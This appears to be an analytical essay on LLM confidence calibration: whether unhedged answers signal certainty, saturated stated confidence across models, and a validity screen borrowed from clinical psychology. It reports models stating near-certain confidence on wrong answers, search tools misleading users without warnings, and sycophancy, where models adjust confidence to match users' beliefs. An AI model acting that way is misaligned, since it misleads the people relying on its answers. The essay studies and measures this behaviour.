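Philosophers have long disagreed about when a person may assert something flatly. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), holds that one should assert something only if one knows it. One of his arguments concerns a lottery. A friend's single ticket in a very large draw almost certainly lost, yet it seems wrong to tell the friend "Your ticket didn't win" when the odds are the only evidence. Williamson explains that the speaker doesn't know the ticket lost. He also points to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", which sound absurd even though both halves could be true.

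Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Certainty* (2008), replies that "It is raining, but it isn't certain that it is" sounds just as odd, and concludes that assertion requires certainty. Kent Bach, in *Applying Pragmatics to Epistemology* (2008), requires only that speakers believe what they assert. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), doesn't require even belief. Her best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but properly tells her pupils what the scientific evidence supports.

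Only Stanley's position gives much direct support to reading a flat answer as a claim of full confidence. On Williamson's view, a speaker who gives a flat answer claims to know it, which doesn't translate neatly into a percentage. On Bach's view, a speaker who is 80% sure may well believe the answer and can state it without a hedge and without breaking the rules of conversation. All of these are rules about when a speaker *may* assert something. A speaker who breaks the rule has still made the assertion, so the flat sentence doesn't reveal how confident the speaker was.

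These positions also assume a speaker who could have hedged or kept quiet. Evaluations often remove that option, as Diniz and colleagues did with an exam prompt that told the model to answer with only a letter. A student who fills in a box on a multiple-choice form under those instructions hasn't claimed to be certain, and it is hard to see why a model would have.

### How people take unhedged answers

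Researchers can measure how people interpret an unhedged answer without settling what it ought to mean. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers had computed from token probabilities.

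In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations, which typically opened with a flat statement ("The answer is ...") and then gave reasons for it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

| Model and question type | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
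|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the wording. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant. Readers took the wording into account, and their estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. For each step, the data were more than 100 times as probable if the wording made a difference as if it made none. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

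Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", although the longer texts did not help them spot errors (AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentences). Two answers with identical wording about certainty can therefore leave readers with different levels of confidence, which makes it hard to assign one number to an unhedged answer.

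The study has two limits as evidence about flat answers. No participant saw an answer with neither an explanation nor a statement of confidence, so the results don't show what probability a reader assigns to a bare "Canberra". The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left accuracy at 50% to 63%. Participants who expected a model to perform as it does on ordinary questions would have overestimated its accuracy on this set, even if they interpreted its wording correctly.

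*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that opened with a given phrase, which is a measure of behaviour rather than estimates.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
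| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Of these phrases, "I would answer it's" is the closest to a flat answer, as it contains no word for doubt or certainty. People relied on it about as often as on "fairly sure" and clearly less often than on "certain". This is weak evidence against treating a missing hedge as equivalent to "I am certain", because the phrase may itself sound tentative and the sample is probably small. The shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the 68% would have a standard error of about 9 points.

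*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) cites a user study by Kim and colleagues (2024) which suggests that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce overreliance on language models when people are looking for information.

### Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

Yona and colleagues turn the reader's view into a metric. They define the *decisiveness* of a statement as the probability that someone would give to its being true, judging only from the response. They then compare it with the model's *intrinsic confidence*, which they estimate by asking the same question again and checking whether the new answers contradict the original one. With *k* new answers, of which *c* contradict statement *A*, the confidence is

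$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

and the *faithfulness* of a response *R* containing *n* statements is

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R}\big|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives a politician's year of birth as 1961, without a hedge, and 8 of 20 new answers name a different year. Its confidence is then 0.6. If the unhedged answer has a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. A response such as "I think it was 1961" would score 1 if readers took it to mean 60% confidence.

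Faithfulness differs from calibration because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Yona and colleagues defend this by imagining a model that is very confident in falsehoods it learned from conspiracy material. To be well calibrated, the model would have to hedge these claims heavily, which would misrepresent its internal state. They add that a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which would make the hedges useless.

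Both points are fair, but suppose that in the same thought experiment the model repeats a falsehood in all 20 new answers and states it without a hedge. Its faithfulness is then a perfect 1, yet the reader is badly misled. Faithfulness tests whether the wording matches the model's confidence, so we need calibration to tell whether that confidence is justified.

When the metric is averaged over many questions, it has a weakness similar to that of the full-confidence reading. If every answer has a decisiveness of 1, each answer's faithfulness equals its confidence, so the average is just the model's mean confidence. Yona and colleagues note this and therefore compare models using a conditional average, the *conditional mean faithful generation* score (cMFG). It sorts answers into ten confidence bins and weights each bin equally, as if confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

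They take 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, on the grounds that a model reaches it by always answering decisively or by answering at a random level of decisiveness. The calculation supports the first half of that claim. For a constant decisiveness *d* and evenly spread confidence *v*,

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - |d - v|\big)\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

which is 0.5 when *d* is 1. It is higher for anything in between, as these values show.

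| Wording, unrelated to confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Fully decisive or not at all, by coin toss | 0.50 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.67 |
| Always halfway (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.75 |

Wording that carries no information scores 0.5 only if each answer has either no hedge or the strongest possible hedge. A model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would score 0.75.

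Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models expressed uncertainty, and cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges where appropriate, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. That is above 0.5 but below what a model would score by giving the same vague hedge on every answer. The weak correlation they found between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence that the hedges were badly placed, because a constant hedge can't produce a correlation.

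*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 19 models, including GPT-5, on ten datasets. When prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, cMFG was again close to 0.5 or lower, and mean decisiveness was near 1.0 even when the models were very unsure. Prompts that asked for uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, but the correlation between decisiveness and confidence remained weak.

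Both studies used another language model to score decisiveness, so the claim that flat answers come across as certain depends on a model's judgment. Liu and colleagues checked the earlier scoring method on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.67 for their own method. But they had rewritten every answer in this check to include a hedge, as Yona and colleagues had done in theirs, so neither check measured how people would rate a short answer with no hedge. Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with human ratings of 800 longer texts and found a correlation of 0.68.

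### Letting the model's habits decide

A model's hedges might express a different level of confidence from the one readers infer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define each hedge by how the model uses it. For each expression, such as "I think", they average the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it. They treat the absence of a hedge as another expression and measure it the same way. An unhedged answer then stands for the model's average confidence when it doesn't hedge, so there is no need to assume it means 100%.

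Liu and Cohan found that the unhedged answer was one of the more dependable expressions of confidence across 13 models and 11 datasets. They ranked each model's expressions by average confidence and measured how well the rankings agreed across datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when they removed unhedged answers. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such drop. For most models, then, whether they hedged was a more consistent indicator of confidence than which hedge they chose.

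This is the best evidence that a missing hedge can be informative, but it comes from models instructed to hedge when uncertain. A missing hedge is informative only if the model would have hedged in other circumstances. If a model never hedges, the average confidence behind its unhedged answers is its average confidence over all its answers, which can't distinguish one answer from another. The faithfulness scores have the same problem. The simple average just gives the model's mean confidence, and cMFG is about 0.5 however confident the model is.

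The values also predict confidence less accurately on other datasets. When Liu and Cohan used the average confidence behind an expression to predict a model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. For sentences from other datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. An evaluator who wants to know how much confidence an unhedged answer reflects therefore has to measure it on the task being evaluated.

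### Choosing a reading

The no-information reading is right if the evaluator wants to find out how much information a model has about its own reliability. The models that Yona and colleagues tested gave unhedged answers to questions even when their repeated answers disagreed, so a missing hedge did not indicate internal certainty. Entering 100% for model B would attribute to it a belief that nobody has measured. The evaluator should leave the field empty and estimate the model's confidence another way.

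Leaving the confidence field empty omits part of what a model communicates. A person who asks model B for a drug dose and gets an unhedged wrong answer has received no warning, even though the model never claimed to be sure. Reading the answer as fully confident is closer to the truth here, and the resulting 20% figure is easy to interpret as how often model B gives a wrong answer without any warning. The figure is worth reporting in those terms, but calling it a calibration error would suggest that somebody compared the model's confidence with its accuracy.

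Even for this purpose, 100% stands in for something researchers can measure: how likely readers think the model's answers are to be right. If readers on average gave model B's unhedged answers a 90% chance of being right, the gap between their trust and its 80% accuracy would be 10 points, half the gap calculated by assuming full confidence. That gap would depend on the readers as well as the model, and it could change as they gained experience. Someone who has used model B for a year and noticed that it never hedges has no reason to treat its unhedged answers as claims of certainty. They would do best to give each answer about an 80% chance of being right, based on the model's accuracy alone.

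## How common are models that hardly ever express uncertainty?

Most small open models give no usable confidence signal when an evaluator asks for a simple percentage, so the choice between the two readings matters. Large commercial models vary much more, and the same model's confidence can look saturated on one test and informative on another. Most of this evidence concerns numbers that evaluators requested, and fewer researchers have counted hedges in ordinary text.

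### Small open models

Cacioli preregistered a study of seven instruction-tuned models on 524 trivia questions, fixing its predictions, thresholds and decision rules in a public archive in April 2026. The models, all from 2024 or January 2025, were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Cacioli prompted each model to answer and then state its confidence from 0 to 100%.

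Averaged over the models, 91.7% of the readable confidence values were 95 or higher, and the individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Cacioli had predicted an average of more than 60%. The models' accuracy was only 59% to 76%. Two of the models never gave a confidence value below 50.

At least some of the lower values were meaningful. DeepSeek's model tended to state lower confidence when it wrote a longer chain of reasoning, with a correlation of −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty.

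Cacioli also tried a scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", hoping that words would spread out the models' confidence ratings. Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, and only Llama 3.1 8B kept a normal accuracy, 65.2%, on the minority of its replies that the parser could read. The prompt's wording may have caused this. It told models to classify "the answer above" before any answer existed and forbade reasoning or explanation, so a model could easily have skipped the trivia question. The result is therefore weak evidence about verbal scales in general.

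The percentages are more reliable, but they describe a narrow setting. One author, Cacioli, tested small, compressed models with one numeric prompt and one set of questions. He used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and random sampling might have produced more varied numbers. He cites work by Kumaran and colleagues that found graded confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a model three times the size of the largest one in his study.

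### Frontier models on a purpose-built test

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 commercial models for a probability with each answer. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private. A quarter test spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the recall of single words from well-known books. The remaining 50 are "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

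The prompt explained the scale more fully than Cacioli's did, defining 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a Brier score of 0.1875, which a random guesser would get by always stating 25%. Five of the 15 did worse. But all 15 were right far more often than a guesser, so the Brier skill score, with its constant set at each model's own accuracy, is a fairer comparison. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

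| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of the constant | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
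| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |

Twelve of the 15 models have a skill score above zero, so their confidence carried some information about which answers were right. (The scoring rule counts a refusal as an answer with 25% confidence, which may flatter the models that often refused, such as GPT-5 Nano with 18.7%. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models had no refusals.)

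Models could easily supply some of that information by recognising the unknowable questions. A hypothetical model that did so might state 25% on those questions and be right a quarter of the time, then state 95% on all the others and be right 90% of the time. Its skill score would be 0.40, close to the best in the table, even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, since its stated confidence covered the whole range and its accuracy rose with it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was closer to the hypothetical model. Nearly all its values were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence.

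### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Very hard questions reveal saturation quickly, because a model that claims near-certainty on them will usually be wrong. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam and on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four solved almost perfectly.

| Model | Accuracy, easy set | Mean confidence, easy set | Accuracy, hard exam | Mean confidence, hard exam |
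|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 96.4% | 100% | 8.0% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 13.4% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 18.1% | 77% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 20.3% | 55% |

From the easy set to the hard exam, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its mean confidence fell by 7. On the easy set, o1 and o3-mini gave 100% confidence almost every time. By contrast, o3's confidence values on the hard exam were spread almost evenly across the scale, and its calibration error was 34 points, compared with 83 for o1.

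Han and colleagues tested whether o3's more widely spread confidence tracked its accuracy by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. This gave o3 a calibration error of 36, hardly worse than with its own numbers. The calibration curve for o3 also showed no clear rise in accuracy with confidence. When most answers are wrong, any model can reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence, regardless of which answers get the lower numbers.

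A wide spread of confidence values shows that a model's confidence varies, but not that it varies with correctness. o3's spread also depended on the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3 gave no explanation, but its values below 50 on the easy set disappeared and its calibration error there dropped from 24 to 9. All four models were less confident on average on the harder set, so an evaluator could use average confidence to tell a hard test from an easy one, but not to tell which answers are right.

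Later models have much lower calibration errors on the exam, but they also answer more questions correctly, and higher accuracy alone lowers the error. The last column below gives the error each model would have if it always stated 100% confidence, so the gap between the last two columns shows how far the model is from constant certainty. The 2025 figures come from Han and colleagues and the 2026 figures from the leaderboard for the exam by Phan and colleagues.

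| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at a constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
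| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 32 points lower than o1's, but this is not evidence that it is more cautious. Its error is only 3 points below what it would have been if the model had claimed certainty on every answer, while o1's is 9 points below. A model that claimed near-certainty on almost every answer would get about the same result as Gemini. GPT-5.4 Pro has similar accuracy, so it must have stated lower confidence values. Apart from rounding and details of the binning, calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so GPT-5.4 Pro's mean confidence was at most about 82%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limit is about 83%. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from the grading rule, which records a missing confidence value as 100.

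By autumn 2026, the leading entry on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, only 6 points below the error it would have had if it had always claimed certainty. The second entry was right on 46.5% of the questions, almost exactly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was 20 instead of 51, a difference that accuracy can't explain. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry with an accuracy of 46.1%, has no calibration error listed.

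Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench but came close to always reporting certainty on the exam by Phan and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts and questions. Only the ConfidenceBench prompt specified which number to give for a guess. The colour of a kiosk is recognisably something a model has no way to know, whereas an expert chemistry question contains no similar sign that the model's derivation has gone wrong. Calling a model "overconfident" or "saturated" without naming the test is therefore not very informative.

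### Two clinical studies

A doctor or patient may use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients referred for emergency imaging of the heart's arteries. The imaging had shown a blocked artery in 24 of them. In February 2026, each model read each ECG five times in separate chats, answered yes or no, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100%.

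| | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.9% | 92.7% | 0.400 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 75.1% | 72.7% | 0.230 |

Gemini's median confidence was 95% for right and wrong readings alike. Taking the majority verdict of the five readings, it was right on 55.6% of the ECGs. A model with that accuracy that always stated 95% would have a Brier score of 0.402, practically the same as Gemini's. ChatGPT's majority verdicts were right on 66.7%, and a constant 75% would have scored 0.229. (The accuracy of the single readings may differ slightly from that of the majority verdicts.)

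ChatGPT's confidence scores were lower than Gemini's and closer to its true accuracy, so they would have misled readers less, but they were almost as useless for identifying which readings were wrong. The study's estimate is rough because it used only 36 ECGs, and the task was difficult because many of them were chosen from cases that resemble a blockage without being one.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested older models on a much larger scale in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports, and had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each question twice, once with and once without details such as the patient's age. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini gave 84.0% of its answers a 9, Claude gave 70.9% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69.2% of its answers a 10.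 Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a panel of radiologists in 90.5% of the cases the panel checked. The correlation between confidence and grade was at most 0.124.

Most of the serious errors came with a confidence of 8 or more: all 7 of Grok's, 106 of GPT-4o mini's 113 and 16 of Claude's 26. The rates that Shin and colleagues report imply that Claude gave less than 8 to only about 3% of all its answers, but those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. A low rating from Claude was therefore a real warning, although most of its serious errors had higher ratings. An overall correlation can hide such a signal when nearly all the answers are right and nearly all the ratings are the same.

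### Hedging in free text

None of these figures measures how often a model expresses doubt without being asked. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), a study for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers to these 1,600 queries were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 replies, so at least 119 of its wrong answers (89%) came without a warning. Microsoft's Copilot was the only one of the eight tools that declined more questions than it answered.

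The task was unusual because a search tool can check whether it has found the article, so a hedge would have been easy to justify. The study also dates from March 2025, and the companies have since changed both the models and the search software they use.

Like the Tow Center, Yona and colleagues in 2024 and Liu and colleagues in 2025 found that the models of those years rarely hedged without being asked to, including on questions they got wrong. The figures can't form a single trend because the Tow Center counted signals of doubt, while the other two studies measured how decisive the wording sounds.

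Counting refusals is a poor way to measure how often a model hedges. On ConfidenceBench, most refusals were responses to questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. An evaluator who counted every refusal as doubt would have overestimated how cautious the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models were.

### Proposed causes

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions being followed, and often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but argue that post-training lowers calibration even when it raises accuracy. Their main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which documented the effect of RLHF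 on calibration.

That is good evidence about token probabilities, but it is less certain what it implies about saturated percentages. Cacioli had planned to compare stated confidence in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, but dropped the hypothesis before registration because the base model gave no confidence values in trial runs. Post-training therefore introduced a nearly constant percentage where there had been none, rather than damaging a better-calibrated one. In the seven tuned models, token probabilities barely predicted the stated number, perhaps partly because that number hardly varied.

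Human preference for confident wording could explain why post-training has this effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the preference data used for such training and found that annotators were biased against texts that express uncertainty. Training on their choices could teach a model to drop its hedges. The finding establishes a bias in the data, but to show that this bias causes unhedged answers, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and count the hedges in each version. A related effect is sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list it among the effects of RLHF, and it could make a model more or less certain, depending on the user.

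There is more direct evidence that the conversational format affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment, by a team that included Sanz-Guerrero, in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied the same answer. Evaluations that show a model its answer and ask how sure it is may therefore get different figures depending on whether the answer appears in the model's turn or the user's. The effect doesn't explain why confidence fails to vary, because it could raise confidence in all of a model's own answers equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

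Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also blame benchmarks that score both a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance as zero. These explanations could all be true, but none fully accounts for the differences between models with similar training, or for how much a few words in a prompt changed o3's numbers.

### Whether newer models hedge more

Several newer models give more informative confidence numbers when evaluators ask for them. The skill score on ConfidenceBench rises with each version of Claude Opus, from 0.13 to 0.22 to 0.44, and with each version of Claude Sonnet, from −0.03 to 0.11 to 0.32. These models answered the same questions under the same prompt, so the comparison within each family is fair. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, too close to the standard score to separate the two.

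Google's models are an exception to this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved greatly on Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConfidenceBench, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of all 15 models, below both Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence on the ECGs was almost constant. A recent release date therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is usable, particularly for the smaller and cheaper models that companies use in large numbers.

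Whether the newest models volunteer more doubt is a separate question, and the evidence on it is older. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale when the prompt explained what 25% and 50% mean, but it might not write "I'm not sure" to a user who asked only for the answer. GPT-5 did well on ConfidenceBench, but it was among the models whose answers Liu and colleagues found almost uniformly decisive when the prompt didn't ask for confidence.

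## How can an evaluator tell a usable confidence signal from an empty one?

A model's confidence can be informative on one test and nearly uniform on another, so an evaluator has to check whether it is usable on the task in question. Calibration formulas can't be used for this check because they return a number for almost any input. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli proposes running a *validity screen* before any calibration metric to find out whether confidence varies with correctness at all. The second version of the paper, dated November 2026, replaces a first version whose main results were wrong.

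### A check borrowed from clinical psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) asks patients hundreds of true-or-false questions about their symptoms and personality. A patient who ticks "true" for every question will still get a score for every symptom, but those scores won't reflect the patient's health. The questionnaire therefore includes validity scales that detect such patterns, and clinicians read these before the symptom scores.

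*Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration*, a clinic-based study, for example, discarded the rest of a participant's MMPI results if they had answered at random, or mostly "true" or mostly "false" whatever the question. It was more lenient with people who seemed to over-report symptoms, because someone with many physical complaints can also score high on the over-reporting scales. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* dropped patients with random or fixed answers from the study entirely.

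Cacioli names three of the screen's indices after MMPI scales. According to *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, L-r identifies people who deny common shortcomings, Fp-r picks up answers that are unusual even among psychiatric patients, and RBS detects exaggerated memory complaints. The analogy is only to the order in which a clinician works, checking the response pattern before interpreting the scores. Cacioli doesn't claim that models have personalities or try to make an impression.

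### The table behind the screen

The screen requires the evaluator to label each answer correct or incorrect and the model's confidence in it high or low. To get the confidence label, the evaluator can ask the model to keep or withdraw its answer, or can split 0–100 confidence ratings at a threshold. Each answer then falls into one of four cells, defined by its correctness and confidence.

| | Right | Wrong |
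|---|---|---|
| High confidence (kept) | *a* | *b* |
| Low confidence (withdrawn) | *c* | *d* |

Three indices follow from the four counts:

$$L = \frac{b}{b+d} \qquad F_p = \frac{c}{a+c} \qquad RBS = F_p - (1 - L)$$

*L* is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, and *F<sub>p</sub>* is the share of right answers given with low confidence. *RBS* is *F<sub>p</sub>* minus the share of wrong answers given with low confidence, so it should be negative. It equals minus Youden's *J*, an index that W. J. Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. *J* is 1 for a test that flags every sick person and no healthy one, and 0 for a test that flags both groups equally often. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is (1 − *RBS*) / 2, so the two measures are interchangeable.

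If we count model A's 90% answers as high confidence and its 50% answers as low, it has 54 right and 6 wrong answers at high confidence, and 20 right and 20 wrong at low confidence. *L* is 6/26, or 0.23, and *F<sub>p</sub>* is 20/74, or 0.27. *RBS* is −0.50 and AUROC is 0.75, as before. The invented model that states 95% every time and gets 60 of 100 questions right has an *L* of 1, an *F<sub>p</sub>* of 0 and an *RBS* of 0.

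A model that expressed doubt about every answer would also have an *RBS* of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, but its *L* would be 0 and its *F<sub>p</sub>* would be 1. Computing *L* and *F<sub>p</sub>* separately therefore distinguishes it from a model that expresses confidence in every answer. An evaluator who finds constant confidence can try a question that makes it easier for the model to express doubt, which would be pointless if the model already did so every time.

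### From the table to a verdict

Before filling in the table, the evaluator removes every question the model declined to answer and every confidence value that came from the software rather than the model, and reports how many were removed. Model B gave no confidence values, so this step removes all 100 of its rows, even if somebody has entered 100% in each.

The evaluator then compares each index with a threshold. A verdict of Invalid requires the index to cross the threshold and its 95% confidence interval to clear a limit, because a share computed from a few answers is uncertain. For *L* and *F<sub>p</sub>*, Cacioli uses the Wilson interval, which remains usable when a share is close to 0 or 1.

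| Index | Threshold | Invalid if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F<sub>p</sub>* | 0.50 or more | lower bound is above 0.40 | Indeterminate |
| *L* | 0.95 or more | lower bound is above 0.90 | Indeterminate |
| *RBS* | above 0 | whole interval is above 0 | Indeterminate |

The evaluator computes *F<sub>p</sub>* only with at least 10 right answers, *L* only with at least 10 wrong ones, and *RBS* only with both. If no index crosses its threshold, the verdict depends on *RBS*. The signal is Valid only if the whole interval for *RBS* lies below zero, which is evidence that confidence tracks correctness. The verdict is Indeterminate if the interval includes zero and Uncertifiable if *RBS* is unavailable.

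Model A passes because its *RBS* interval runs from about −0.65 to −0.28. The model that always states 95% confidence is rated Invalid because it gave all 40 of its wrong answers with high confidence and the lower bound for *L* is 0.91.

The requirement that *RBS* lie below zero is a recent addition. Cacioli simulated a model that keeps a random 80% of its answers, right or wrong. This empty signal was Valid in about half of the runs under the earlier rules and in 2 or 3% under the new ones. The requirement also makes some weak but real signals fail. A model that keeps 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones is Valid in 77% of runs when it makes 40 errors, and in 99% when it makes 150.

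The screen departs from clinical practice by only warning about one-sided answers. It records the share of answers on the more common side of the table and issues a warning if that share is 0.95 or more, whereas the clinical researchers discarded the MMPI results of participants with a fixed pattern of answers or excluded those participants. The more lenient rule makes sense because a model that is right 97% of the time should be highly confident nearly every time, while an honest patient is unlikely to answer "true" to nearly every question.

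### The number of errors a verdict needs

If a model gives all *n* of its wrong answers with high confidence, *L* is 1 and the Wilson lower bound simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n + z^2} = \frac{n}{n + 3.84}$$

where *z* is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. The bound exceeds 0.90 only when *n* is greater than 9 × 3.84, or 34.6, so the evaluator needs at least 35 errors. A single error with low confidence raises the requirement to 53, and a model whose *L* is exactly 0.95 needs 139.

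Only wrong answers count towards this total, so the number of questions depends on the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Questions needed to expect 35 errors |
|---|---|
| 60% | 88 |
| 90% | 350 |
| 95% | 700 |
| 99% | 3,500 |

The most accurate models are the hardest to certify as always confident, even when wrong, because they make few errors to check. A model that makes 5 errors in 500 questions and reports high confidence on all 5 may do so on every question, or it may report lower confidence on some questions that happen not to include those 5. More correct answers can't distinguish between these cases. Harder questions would produce the needed errors faster, in about 39 questions for a model with 10% accuracy, but the result would then apply to hard questions and not necessarily to the ones users ask.

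### Twenty models that could withdraw their answers

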